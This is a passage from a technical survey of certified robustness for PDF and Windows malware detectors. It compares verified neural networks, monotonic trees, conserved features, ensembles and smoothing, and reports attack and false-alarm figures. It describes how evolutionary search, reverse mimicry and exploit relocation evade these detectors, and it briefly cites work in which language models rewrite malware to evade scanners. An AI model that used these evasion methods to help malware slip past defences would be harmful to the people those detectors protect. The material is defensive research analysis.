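| Robust A | 0% | 36 |
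| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 68 |
| Robust D | 0.03% | not reached |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 0.32% | not reached |
| Robust A+B | 7.38% | not reached |

Chen and colleagues present the last row as a lead of seven percentage points over every other network. That row's 7.38% is the share of test files, 252 of 3,416, for which the attack on Robust A+B failed to find an evasive vector. The attack made no progress after the first 60 of its 200,000 steps. Chen and colleagues also report that the property E attacker, who only inserts paths, evaded Robust A+B on every file. An unlimited attacker can make the same insertions, so an evasive vector exists for each of the 252 files, and the true robust accuracy is 0%.

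The attack also needed few changes for most files. It evaded Robust A+B on about 89% of files with 15 or fewer changed features.

### Searching among working files

A better test uses real PDFs. Xu and colleagues built an evolutionary search that mutates a malicious file and uses a sandbox to discard variants that no longer work. Chen and colleagues improved it so that more of its mutations changed the network's input. The attacker sees the detector's scores but not its weights. Starting from 495 malicious files, the search eventually evaded the ordinary network, the retrained one and Robust A+B on every file.

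| Network | Feature changes, easiest file | Feature changes, hardest file | Mutations, hardest file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49 | 133 | 2 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 39 | 252 | 6 |
| Robust A+B | 159 | 475 | 43 |

A mutation here inserts, deletes or replaces one object, together with everything below it. One mutation was enough to evade the ordinary network on 99.6% of the files, while evading Robust A+B took a median of 11. This is the best evidence that the proofs give some protection outside their own regions, because the easiest evasions no longer work. Adv Retrain A+B trained on examples of the same two kinds of edit, but without a verifier, and six mutations were enough to evade it on every file.

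It is less clear how much this would hinder an attacker. A program makes the mutations, so making 43 of them takes no manual work. Using one desktop computer running 32 virtual machines, the researchers needed between three days and two weeks to evade each network, an average of at most about 41 minutes per file.

The number of changed features is also a doubtful measure of how much effort evasion takes. The gradient attack evaded the ordinary network with at most 19 changes, while the evolutionary search never used fewer than 49. The search inserts large pieces of benign documents, and many of the features this changes probably contribute nothing to the evasion. It made 475 changes on its hardest file, but a more careful attack might need far fewer.

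### Attackers who know the defence

Chen and colleagues then designed attacks that use knowledge of which properties a network has. Against Robust A+B, which guards against edits in one part of the tree, the new attack spreads its edits over different parts. The median number of mutations fell from 11 to 8, but the median number of changed features rose from 228 to 289.

Robust A+B+E resisted attack longer. The ordinary evolutionary search had little success against it, partly because deletions that lowered the score sometimes also removed the exploit. The researchers therefore combined the spreading strategy with one that moves the exploit within the file. After three weeks, the combined attack had reduced ERA to 44%, using at most 14 mutations per file, and then it stalled. They write that the attack would need further improvement to evade the network completely.

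That 44% is the best result any of their networks achieved against a search over working files, but the network that achieved it, Robust A+B+E, has a false positive rate of 1.89%, which makes it hard to deploy. The 44% is also only an ERA. The gradient attack found an evasive vector for every test file, so the network itself does not guarantee that the remaining files are safe. If anything protects them, it is the difficulty of turning such vectors into malware that still runs.

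### Payloads inside benign documents

Reverse mimicry, which puts a malicious payload into a harmless document, falls outside all five properties. Chen and colleagues transferred the suspicious objects from their malicious files into a benign PDF, and 250 of the resulting files still behaved maliciously in the sandbox. The ordinary network, Adv Retrain A+B and Robust A+B detected none of them. Robust A+B+E detected 50.8%, and a monotonic classifier, whose malice score cannot fall when a feature is added, detected 48.8%.

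The paper counts this as a 2% advantage for verified training. The difference is five files, 127 against 122, and all 250 payloads went into the same benign document, so a different host document might well reverse the order. But the gap between these two models and the rest is far too large to explain that way. The region for property E contains every vector that keeps all of a malicious file's paths. A document with a transplanted payload comes close to meeting that condition but usually lacks some of the paths, which may be why the detection rate is only about half.

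The property that appears to protect against reverse mimicry also forces false alarms on benign documents containing scripts.

### Evasive vectors and working files

The gradient attack succeeded on nearly all the vectors, but it looks much less alarming when the vectors are turned into actual files, as Chen and colleagues did for 495 of the test files. In the table, the third column of percentages counts a file as a success for the detector if the network flagged it or if it was no longer malicious. The last column gives the rest, which evaded the network and were still malicious.

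| Network | ERA on vectors | ERA on rebuilt PDFs | ERA if the PDF must still be malicious | Working evasive files, of 495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 28.48% | 98.78% | 6 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 0.6% | 39.39% | 100% | 0 |
| Robust C | 0% | 5.86% | 74.55% | 126 |
| Robust A+B | 7.38% | 99.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 40.61% | 87.88% | 60 |
| Average of all 13 neural networks | 0.62% | 35.23% | 94.25% | 28 |

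The first rise in the averages occurs because features depend on one another. To turn on one feature, the researchers inserted an object from a benign document, along with that object's children. They chose objects with as few children as possible, but the finished file's vector could still differ from the one the attack had found. Robust A+B, an extreme case, flagged 494 of the 495 rebuilt files. The second rise occurs because the attack deletes anything whose removal helps lower the score, including the exploit.

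These results show that a network that fails on nearly every feature vector does not necessarily fail on nearly every piece of malware. A study that reports only the failures on vectors therefore overstates the danger.

These high figures are not evidence that a detector is safe. If the 94.25% measured robustness, the ordinary network, at 98.78%, would be a better choice than Robust A+B+E, at 87.88%, but the evolutionary search evaded the ordinary network on every file, nearly always with one mutation. The monotonic classifiers scored 100% on the same test because every evasive vector the attack found required deleting the exploit. When Chen and colleagues relocated the exploit instead, they evaded the 100-tree monotonic classifier on every file with at most ten changed features. The high figures therefore mostly reflect how crude the conversion was. Even so, the conversion produced 60 working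 evasive files against Robust A+B+E.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with separate tracks for attacks on feature vectors and attacks on the apps themselves. Both tracks require a false positive rate of at most 1%. On their own test data, Robust A+B would meet this limit, but Robust A+B+E would not.

### Features that the malware needs

Attacks on feature vectors are faster than attacks on PDF files, so defenders would like to train on vector attacks and be safe from file attacks. Chen and colleagues cite *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019) as showing that this robustness carries over. In that paper, Tong, Li and colleagues found that it carries over for some features but only partly for structural paths, the kind that Chen and colleagues use.

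The study covered four support vector machine detectors: the 2013 and 2016 versions of Hidost, and two approximations of PDFrate built on its 135 documented features. One approximation uses the features' numerical values, while the other records only whether each value is zero. The defence was to retrain repeatedly on evasive examples until the attack found no new ones or a set number of rounds had passed.

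For the attack on vectors, they had the attacker look for an edited vector x′ that minimises

f(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖²,

where f is the malice score and the second term charges the attacker for moving away from the original vector x. A small λ makes large changes cheap and so gives a stronger attacker. For comparison, they retrained each detector directly on working files from the evolutionary search of Xu and colleagues, starting from 40 malicious PDFs. They then ran that search against every version, using 100 other malicious PDFs. The table gives the percentage of those 100 on which the search failed.

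| Detector | Original | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on vectors, conserved features fixed | Retrained on working files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost, 2016 | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate, numerical | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFrate, binary | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The 16% in the first row corrects an older result. Xu and colleagues had reported evading this detector on every file, but Tong and colleagues found a flaw in the attack's software that made it evaluate the wrong feature vectors. The corrected attack still succeeded on 84 files out of 100. The same flaw might explain why the detector seemed to miss so many unedited files in the original experiment.

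Retraining on vectors was enough to protect the PDFrate detectors from the search, but the search still succeeded on 38 and 30 files against the two versions of Hidost. Tong and colleagues suspected that retraining fell short because the attack on vectors made changes no attacker would make, such as deleting the script. So they looked for *conserved features*, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function.

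To find the conserved features, the researchers removed objects from malicious files one at a time and ran each result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour survived, the feature was not conserved. They then tried replacing the remaining candidates with harmless objects, and merged the results from many files into a single list. The list has 8 of the 6,087 features for the 2013 version of Hidost, 7 of 961 for the 2016 version, and 4 of 135 for binary PDFrate. It includes paths that lead to a script, such as /OpenAction/JS, but also /Pages, which is just as common in harmless documents.

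A standard statistical method for feature selection would not have produced this list. When the researchers used one to select the eight most useful features, only three were conserved, and they had to expand the selection to 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. Many features correlate with malware only because malware writers don't bother to include details such as an author's name, which an attacker can easily add.

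The fix was to repeat the training on vectors while requiring x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i. The share of files on which the search failed rose from 62% to 87% for the older Hidost and from 70% to 100% for the newer one. Detection of unedited malware at low false positive rates also fell less than with plain retraining on vectors. The results can depend heavily on which features are held fixed. With only the JavaScript features fixed, the search failed on 100% of files for the older detector but only 53% for the newer one.

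A detector that uses only the eight conserved features also withstood the search on all 100 files, but it would be too inaccurate to use in practice. At a 4% false positive rate, it missed 11% of ordinary malware.

The detectors were tested against attacks they had not trained on. Those retrained on working files had learned to resist one search and little else. Against MalGAN, an attack in which one neural network learns which features to add, most of them caught none of the malicious examples, while the detectors trained with conserved features caught all of them. MalGAN changes only feature vectors, but additions of this kind are easy to make in a real file. Another attack hid important keywords from PDFrate's feature extractor. A detector based only on conserved features caught 0% of these files, but the binary PDFrate detector that had trained with those features held fixed still caught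 98%. Tong and colleagues call it surprising that the training helps even when an attack defeats the conserved features, and they have no firm explanation.

Holding features fixed would be easy to combine with verification. A box already gives every feature a lower and an upper limit, so fixing a conserved feature only requires setting both limits to its original value. The deletion regions would then exclude the blank page left when an attacker removes the script, and the network would not have to classify that page as malicious. This might allow larger regions at the same false positive rate, though neither paper tests this. The guarantee would be narrower, however, because an attacker who relocates the exploit changes some of these features, which would put the edited file outside the region. The list of conserved features also depends on the malware used to find them, and 14% of the malicious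 test files in the study contained no JavaScript.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in other fields in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, and the answer again depended on the field. Training on impossible examples completely protected botnet traffic detectors against a realistic attack, but it only partly protected text classifiers and gave Windows malware detectors little or no protection. The researchers attribute the difference to how the two kinds of attack change the data. In the botnet data, the impossible examples moved in almost the same direction as the realistic ones, while for Windows malware they moved in other directions and not nearly as far. Impossible examples are attractive because they are much faster to generate, at 0.002 seconds each compared with 45 seconds for a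 realistic malware example.

### New tools and new kinds of edit

Recent work on automated attacks mostly concerns programs and apps, but its main lesson, that a detector hardened against some edits may still be vulnerable to others, also applies to PDFs. *LLMalMorph* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf language models can rewrite malware so that scanners detect it less often, and that the malware often still works. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose edits to malicious Android apps, and used its output to harden detectors. Attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had only the edits used in the hardening, and 91.3% of the time when twice as many kinds of edit were available.

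McFadden and colleagues distinguish an attacker's strategy from the set of edits the attacker can make. This distinction applies well to certificates because a new kind of edit can immediately move a file out of a certified region, while a better strategy doesn't help an attacker who stays inside it.

An attacker may also be able to avoid the detector altogether. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that malware detection in Gmail depends partly on a separate neural network that identifies a file's type, and that changing a few bytes can make this network misidentify the file. A certificate for a PDF detector does not cover this attack, because a misidentified malicious PDF may never reach the detector. Fairly simple defences made the file-type network considerably harder to fool.

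## Guarantees that follow from the model's design

The proofs described so far apply to a network that has already been trained. A verifier checks the malicious test files one at a time, and a file it hasn't checked has no guarantee. The alternative is to restrict the model before training so that certain edits cannot lower its malice score, whatever weights it ends up with. Proving this takes only a few lines, and the proof also covers files that nobody has seen yet. But the restriction rules out some accurate models.

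### Scores that can only rise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied this idea to Windows programs. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. A classifier with malice score f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Suppose the detector flags every file that scores at least τ, and that it flags x. An attacker who can only raise features produces some x′ ≥ x. Then f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ, so the detector also flags x′. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole model and raises any number of features. The guarantee doesn't cover malware that the detector misses before any edit, so the VRA for insertion is the share of malware it detects.

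Incer and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Wherever a tree splits on a feature, training forces every output on the high side to be at least as large as every output on the low side.

In a monotonic model, the presence of a feature can never count in a file's favour. Microsoft explains in a security blog post, which credits the Berkeley work, that monotonic models "only look for malicious features". A monotonic PDF detector cannot use even /Metadata, one of the strongest signs of a harmless document.

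The guarantee also requires features that attackers can't easily lower. Incer and colleagues reviewed 13 categories of features and kept all or part of eight. They kept imported library functions, for example, because a program usually needs the functions it imports, while adding unused ones is trivial. An attacker can load a function later instead of importing it at the start, so the researchers merged those two features into one. They dropped network addresses, which attackers can change at will.

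On a collection of over a million programs, the resulting detector caught 62% of newer malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% lower than the detection rate of an ordinary classifier with all the features. The two classifiers differ in both their features and their model type, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from monotonicity.

### Monotonic trees on PDFs

Chen and colleagues trained four monotonic detectors on the same PDFs as their neural networks. Training took at most eight minutes.

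| Trees | FPR | Reported VRA, insertion (B, D and E) | Malware detected, from error counts | VRA, deletion within one subtree (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.89% | 98.91% | 99.54% | 5.74% |
| 100 | 1.78% | 99.04% | 99.68% | 7.67% |
| 1,000 | 1.78% | 99.06% | 99.71% | 8.78% |
| 2,000 | 1.78% | 99.06% | 99.71% | 8.78% |

The reported insertion figures are slightly too low. They equal each model's accuracy on all test files, so they count mistakes on benign files, but VRA covers only malware. The 1,000-tree model's accuracy of 99.06% means 58 errors in 6,146 files. The FPR implies that 48 of these are false positives, so the model missed 10 malicious files and detected 99.71% of the malware.

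Robust E, the neural network trained with a verifier to resist insertion anywhere, has a false positive rate of 1.93%, about the same as these trees. This fits the earlier argument that property E makes false alarms unavoidable under any training method.

The models are weakest against deletion, probably because, as with Robust B, their decisions depend on paths that deletion can remove. All four models have a VRA of 0 for deletion within two subtrees.

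Checking deletion exactly, however, takes only one evaluation per subtree and no relaxation. Within a deletion box, a monotonic score is lowest when the whole subtree is gone. If the detector flags that vector, it flags every partial deletion too; otherwise, the vector is a counterexample. By this argument, the deletion figures that the paper reports as lower bounds are the true robust accuracies.

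The same argument covers mixed edits. If the detector still flags a file no matter which single subtree is removed, it also flags every version in which the attacker completely rewrites one subtree and adds paths anywhere else, because each version still contains all the original paths outside the rewritten subtree. Fewer than 9% of the test files have this protection, but the neural networks' certificates don't cover such combinations of edits.

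Chen and colleagues used an integer program to compute the smallest number of feature changes needed to evade a set of trees. Two deletions were enough for 10% of the files to evade the 10-tree model, and 15 changes were enough for every file to evade all four models. These changes removed the exploit, which is why the successful attack described earlier moved it instead.

### Monotonic features

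The proof for monotonic classifiers assumes that the attacker can only increase the values in a feature vector. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, relate these values to changes in the file itself. Let M be the set of changes that an attacker can make, and write P ≼ P′ if some sequence of changes in M turns program P into P′. A feature mapping φ is monotonic if P ≼ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).

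Their first proposition is that a monotonic feature mapping followed by a monotonic classifier is robust against every attacker limited to M. If P ≼ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). This holds for any number of changes, which suits malware because people don't check whether a malicious program has grown.

Many common features are not monotonic. For example, an attacker can lower the share of a program's text that consists of a certain character by adding text without that character. The Hidost extractor has a similar problem, because one added reference can make existing paths disappear from the vector, as the earlier example with /Root/Metadata showed. The insertion guarantee for monotonic PDF trees therefore holds for vectors, but an attacker who inserts such a reference into the PDF may escape it.

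The second proposition is the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a monotonic classifier. One such transformation replaces the whole feature vector with the detector's own label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change turns a 1 into a 0, so this single new feature is monotonic, and so is a classifier that outputs it.

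The published proof instead orders vectors by score and assumes that permitted changes never lower the score. The paper's definition of robustness does not guarantee this, since a score may fall and still stay above the threshold. The version of the proof that uses labels avoids this gap. In principle, then, requiring monotonicity excludes no robust detector if the features can be transformed first. The proposition does not help find the transformation, because the one in the proof already contains the finished detector.

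Gimenez and colleagues try to learn a useful transformation with a system called ERDALT. If an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer, L, can learn such sums, and a monotonic network processes the results. Each edit changes the feature vector by some amount δ. If L(δ) ≥ 0 for every possible δ, no sequence of edits can lower any input to the monotonic network, because L is linear and the effects of the edits add up.

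In practice, ERDALT is only empirically robust. The proof requires a finite list, known during training, of every δ that attackers can cause, but the real system learns from 1,033 example attacks. A new kind of edit may have a δ for which L(δ) is negative. The same edit may also affect different programs differently, and training only penalises negative values of L(δ) rather than ruling them out.

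The tests used Windows programs. AUC is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one. The last column gives the share of 200 detected malicious programs that were still detected under eight automated attacks.

| Features | Model | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set (EMBER) | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Standard set | Monotonic network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
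| Standard set | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Standard set, without features that the example attacks lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic network | 69.0% | 100% |

A monotonic network on features that attackers can lower did worse than an ordinary network on both measures, so meeting only half of the first proposition's conditions is not enough. With suitable features, the monotonic network withstood every attack, but its AUC was very poor. ERDALT is a good compromise, though dropping the features that the example attacks had lowered and training a random forest on the rest worked even better on these attacks.

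### Properties proved for every input

Monotonicity is a global property, meaning that it covers all possible inputs, whereas local robustness concerns a single file. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) wanted to guarantee other global properties too, because attackers' files change over time and a high VRA on a test set may not carry over to later files. They define five properties, some of which refer to low-cost features, which an attacker can change with almost no effort.

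| Property | Requirement for every input |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The score never falls when a chosen feature rises |
| Stability | Changing a chosen feature moves the score by at most a fixed amount |
| High confidence | If the model is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing a low-cost feature cannot flip the label |
| Redundancy | To flip such a confident label, an attacker must change low-cost features from several groups at once |
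| Small neighbourhood | Small changes to all features together move the score only slightly |

The model is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. Training alternates between improving the model and repairing it:

1. Add a decision tree to improve accuracy, and convert it to rules.
2. Use an integer program to search all possible inputs for a pair that violates a property.
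3. If there is such a pair, add a constraint that forbids the violation, retrain under all the constraints so far, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, the properties hold for every input. Go back to step 1 until the model is large enough.

One model, for example, detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Adding background threads to a page should never make it look less suspicious, but the solver found that the model gave a page with three threads a lower score than an otherwise identical page with one. The two pages triggered different rules, so the repair required the number in the three-thread page's rule to be at least as large as that in the one-thread page's rule.

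The loop can fail if the constraints contradict each other, but it succeeded for all 15 models in the study. The table compares these models with ordinary boosted trees, which train in about a minute.

| Task | Features | Median training time | Detection rate, before and after | FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining websites, four properties together | 7 | 25 minutes | 100%, 100% | 0.3%, 3.2% |
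| Twitter spam accounts, five together | 15 | 29 hours | 87.0%, 81.6% | 2.3%, 2.4% |
| Twitter spam links, one at a time | 25 | 3 days | 99.0%, 92.9% to 97.6% | 1.5%, 2.8% to 5.4% |

These drawbacks are moderate for spam accounts, but a tenfold rise in false alarms would be serious for a malware detector. Enforcing the high-confidence property has a clear advantage over dropping every feature that attackers can manipulate. On spam links, a model without those features detected only 79.9% of the malicious links, while a model that kept them and had the property detected 97.6%, though its FPR was 5.4%. The guarantee covers only inputs that the model already classified with high confidence.

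None of these tests involved PDFs. Training took three days with 25 features, so the same procedure probably would not work with 3,514.

### Leaving out one subtree at a time

A detector can also get a guarantee by judging several reduced copies of each file. In the PDF study, Chen and colleagues built one called Ensemble A+B around an ordinary neural network b. For each subtree k, let x₋ₖ be the file's vector with all the features of that subtree set to 0. The ensemble's rule is

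F(x) = malicious if b(x₋ₖ) = malicious for at least one k.

Suppose an attacker turns x into x′ by changing only subtree k. Removing that subtree from both vectors makes them identical, so x′₋ₖ = x₋ₖ. If b labels x₋ₖ malicious, the ensemble flags x′, whatever the attacker put in subtree k.

When the attacker adds a subtree that the file didn't have, the copy without it is the original file, so the guarantee only requires b to detect the original. On this basis the paper credits the ensemble with property B for 99.97% of the test files, the share of malware it detects. But property B also covers additions to an existing subtree, such as extra pages. Then b must detect the file with all of /Root/Pages missing, which doesn't follow from detecting the original.

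The true figure is probably still very high. An attack that deleted features within one subtree fooled b on only 0.5% of the files. If that attack continued until the subtree was empty, as the insertion attack did until it was full, then b recognises every reduced copy of the other 99.5%. For those files, the ensemble would withstand any change within one subtree, including replacement. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the formula.

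Ensemble A+B took two minutes to train and has an FPR of 0.26%, compared with 84 minutes and 0.56% for Robust A+B. It raises more false alarms than the ordinary network, whose FPR is 0.07%, presumably because each benign file has several chances to look malicious. Its guarantees don't extend far beyond one subtree, with a VRA of 7.43% for deletion within two subtrees and 0 for properties D and E. The evolutionary search evaded it on every file by changing between 134 and 300 features, compared with 159 to 475 for Robust A+B.

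A second design, Ensemble D, shows that this kind of argument can fail. It judges each subtree alone and flags a file if any of them looks malicious. The design relies on the last subtree remaining recognisable after an attacker inserts into the other 41. The attacker can choose which subtree to leave unchanged, including /Root/Type, which doesn't indicate whether a file is malicious. The ensemble's VRA was 0 for all five properties.

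### Certificates from a vote

Randomized smoothing also classifies altered copies of a file, but it takes a majority vote. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a limited edit to the file can't change enough votes to reverse the result.

*DRSM*, by Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), uses a version without any randomness. It cuts a Windows program of up to 2 MB into equal windows, and a neural network that reads raw bytes votes on each one. An edit to one continuous block of p bytes can touch at most

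Δ = ⌈p / w⌉ + 1

windows of w bytes, where the brackets mean rounding up and the extra 1 allows for a block that straddles a boundary. Each changed vote takes one from "malicious" and gives one to "benign", so the lead shrinks by at most 2Δ. With eight windows of 256 KB, an edit of up to 255 KB can affect two votes. A malicious file that wins by six votes to two is therefore safe, since the worst outcome is a tie and ties count as malicious.

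| Windows | Accuracy on unedited files | Certified accuracy, two votes changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.18% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | 93.30% | 49.17% |
| 24 | 90.24% | 53.97% |

The same network has an accuracy of 98.61% when it reads the whole file. Using more windows seems to give more protection, but each window is smaller. With 24 windows, two votes correspond to an edit of about 85 KB, a third of what the eight-window model covers. Certified accuracy also includes benign files, so it isn't directly comparable with VRA.

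Saha and colleagues say their attacker may overwrite, append or insert bytes. The formula works for overwriting and appending, but inserting bytes in the middle shifts all later bytes and can alter every later window. The detector did resist several attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. One of these, which moves code around within the program, succeeded on 89.5% of files against the original network and on 1% to 42% against the windowed versions. Nobody tried an attack designed to alter every window.

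Other smoothing methods do use random copies, so their certificates are probabilistic. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, make 50 copies of a program's vector of 2,381 features. In each copy they set a random fifth of the feature groups to zero and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. From the vote they compute p, a lower limit on the majority label's true share at 99.9% confidence, and then a radius

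R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The label is supposed to stay the same for every vector closer than R in ordinary straight-line distance. If 90 of 100 copies agree and σ is 0.3, R is about 0.23.

With 50 copies and σ = 0.3, the certified radius is below 0.3 even when the vote is unanimous. Turning one PDF path feature on or off moves the vector by 1, so the certificate would not cover even one such change.

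The proof also does not establish the certificate for the method as described. Its formula comes from a theorem about noise added to every feature, but here any given feature is unchanged in about 72% of copies. For example, a classifier could use one feature and label a file "malicious" if its value is 0 or at least 1. For a file with the value 1, about 96% of the copies are labeled "malicious", and the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. If an attacker lowers the value to 0.99, which is within that radius, every copy that leaves it unchanged is labeled "benign", and the majority flips.

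The experiments provide little evidence about this. A tool that rewrites malicious programs barely affected the unprotected classifier, which still caught 99.80% of them, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier had a clear advantage only when Giri and colleagues added artificial noise of the kind used in its training. They also mention a 2024 system for PDFs, Gao and Yan's CertRob, which applies smoothing under constraints on how features can change.

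### How the guarantees compare

| Route | Scope | Permitted edits | Cost | Tested on PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified network, Robust A+B (Chen and colleagues) | Each file with a successful proof | Insertion or deletion within one subtree; often deletion within two | FPR rises from 0.07% to 0.56% | Yes |
| Monotonic trees (Incer and colleagues) | Every malicious file the model detects | Any rise in feature values | FPR of 1.8% to 1.9% on PDFs | Yes |
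| Ensemble A+B | Every file whose reduced copies all look malicious | Any change within one subtree | FPR of 0.26% | Yes |
| ERDALT (Gimenez and colleagues) | None in practice | Edits like those in the training examples | Slightly higher AUC than an ordinary network | No |
| Train and repair (Chen and colleagues, 2021) | Every possible input | Depends on the property | Spam accounts: detection falls by 5.4 points | No |
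| Window voting (Saha and colleagues) | Each file with a wide enough majority | One block of overwritten or appended bytes | With eight windows, accuracy falls by 0.8 points | No |
| Random copies (Giri and colleagues) | Each file, at 99.9% confidence if the proof were valid | Very small changes to the feature vector | None on unedited files | Not this version |

In the PDF experiments, protecting against insertions did not require a neural network verifier. Monotonic trees match Robust E for insertion anywhere, and Ensemble A+B protects against changes within one subtree with fewer than half the false alarms of Robust A+B. Verified training adds resistance to deletion within two subtrees, which the verifier proved for most files with Robust A+B, for few with the ensemble and for none with the monotonic trees.

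## Tests on newer files and on other kinds of malware

The PDFs in Contagio date from 2013 or earlier. A later study ran one of Chen and colleagues' networks on tens of thousands of newer files. Other researchers have applied verification to detectors for Windows programs, where it is harder to decide which changes a certificate should cover.

### The verified network on newer PDFs

Liu and colleagues tested Robust A+B+E, the network trained with a verifier for properties A, B and E, on a newer collection of files, using its released weights without retraining. They also tested a detector from Tong and colleagues, a support vector machine hardened with seven conserved features held fixed. The collection has about 21,000 malicious PDFs from a public 2022 dataset and 24,000 benign ones from the internet, including bills, books and interactive forms.

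| Detector | Files | Accuracy | Malware detected | Benign files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust A+B+E | Contagio | 99.15% | 99.97% | 98.11% |
| Robust A+B+E | Newer | 85.15% | 97.04% | 74.72% |
| Tong and colleagues | Contagio | 97.58% | 99.75% | 95.04% |
| Tong and colleagues | Newer | 92.04% | 97.31% | 87.41% |

The Contagio figures for Robust A+B+E match those in the original paper. On the newer files, the network still detects most malware but wrongly flags a quarter of the benign documents, about 6,100 files. In the earlier example of a million PDFs, 100 of them malicious, it would raise about 253,000 false alarms instead of 18,898.

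Liu and colleagues suggest that benign PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones, and that both hardened detectors are weighted too heavily toward catching edited malware. Two more specific reasons seem plausible from the network's design, though nobody has tested them on these files. The network's input covers only the 3,514 paths on its feature list, so a new document whose paths are mostly missing from the list may look as sparse as malware. Property E also makes the network more likely to flag documents with scripts, which interactive forms often contain.

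Besides being newer, some of the benign files come from a PDF Association collection called the "stressful" corpus, presumably chosen to strain PDF software, so a false alarm rate of a quarter may be too high an estimate for everyday documents. The study also didn't test the ordinary network or Robust A+B on the newer files, so we can't tell how much verified training contributes to the false alarms. The path features alone don't explain them, since the detector from Tong and colleagues also uses structural paths and flagged only half as many benign files.

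The old certificates don't cover the newer malware, which would need its own proofs unless the detector had a global property. Liu and colleagues did not compute VRA on the newer files, but it could not exceed 97.04% for any of the properties, because a file's own vector always lies in its input region.

### Attacks on the released network

The study also tested attacks on the detectors' inputs. For the two path-based detectors, the gradient attack uses the model's internals to choose which path features to flip, with a budget of 1,000. The genetic attack uses only the detector's scores. It keeps a population of 100 candidates and recombines and mutates the best ones over ten generations.

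| Detector | Still detected, gradient attack | Still detected, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 81% |
| Tong and colleagues | 94% | 71% |
| Object-graph detector from Liu and colleagues | 98% | 99% |

The zero does not contradict the certificates, because the attack can flip any feature in either direction. For example, turning off one path under /Root/OpenAction and turning on another under /Root/Pages takes the vector outside the regions for all three properties. Chen and colleagues also got zero with their unlimited gradient attack. An evasive vector made by only adding paths to one of the 3,040 files with a proof of property E would contradict a certificate and reveal an error in the verifier.

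The 81% isn't evidence of robustness either. The gradient attack showed that evasive vectors exist for every file, so the genetic attack must have failed to find most of them.

In their survey of earlier work, Liu and colleagues mistakenly give 50.8% as the success rate against Robust A+B+E of reverse mimicry, the attack that puts a malicious payload into a benign PDF. In the original paper, 50.8% is the share of these files that the network still detected, so the attack succeeded on 49.2%. In Liu and colleagues' own test, the network also detected more than half.

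### Reading a PDF as a graph of objects

Liu and colleagues blame the old feature sets for both the false alarms and the successful attacks, and propose a different representation. Each object in the PDF becomes a node in a graph, and each reference becomes an edge. Their software first rewrites every entry in a fixed format. In the small example file from the first section, the reference to the script becomes:

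```
1-0, /OpenAction/JS, ref, 2-0
```

The line gives the object's number and version, the key, the type of value, and the value itself. A language model, BERT, turns each object into a vector of 512 numbers. It learns to do this by filling in hidden entries and by guessing whether one object refers to another. A graph neural network then updates the vector h of each object v using the vectors of its neighbours u:

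new hᵥ = MLP((1 + ε)hᵥ + Σ hᵤ)

Here MLP is a small neural network and ε is a number that training adjusts. After two such layers, the model classifies the whole graph.

A new reference leaves the graph's existing edges in place, whereas it can remove existing paths in the Hidost extractor. But the language model receives only the keys and value types, so this detector, like Hidost, cannot distinguish a harmless script from an exploit stored in the same place.

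| Version | Accuracy, newer files | Benign passed, newer files | Reverse mimicry detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Contagio only | 94.40% | 91.40% | 42% |
| BERT trained on both collections | 96.62% | 95.23% | 100% |
| BERT trained on both collections, graph removed | 96.10% | 94.36% | 0% |

The paper's main claims, a false positive rate of 0.07% and complete resistance to reverse mimicry, are for the version in the second row. Its false positive rate is 0.07% on Contagio but 4.77% on the newer files. That version's language model had also trained on most of the newer files, though without their labels, so the first row, with a false positive rate of 8.6%, is a fairer guide to performance on unfamiliar documents. Both versions still pass far more benign files than Robust A+B+E.

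Removing the graph lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point but eliminates all resistance to reverse mimicry, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely show the difference.

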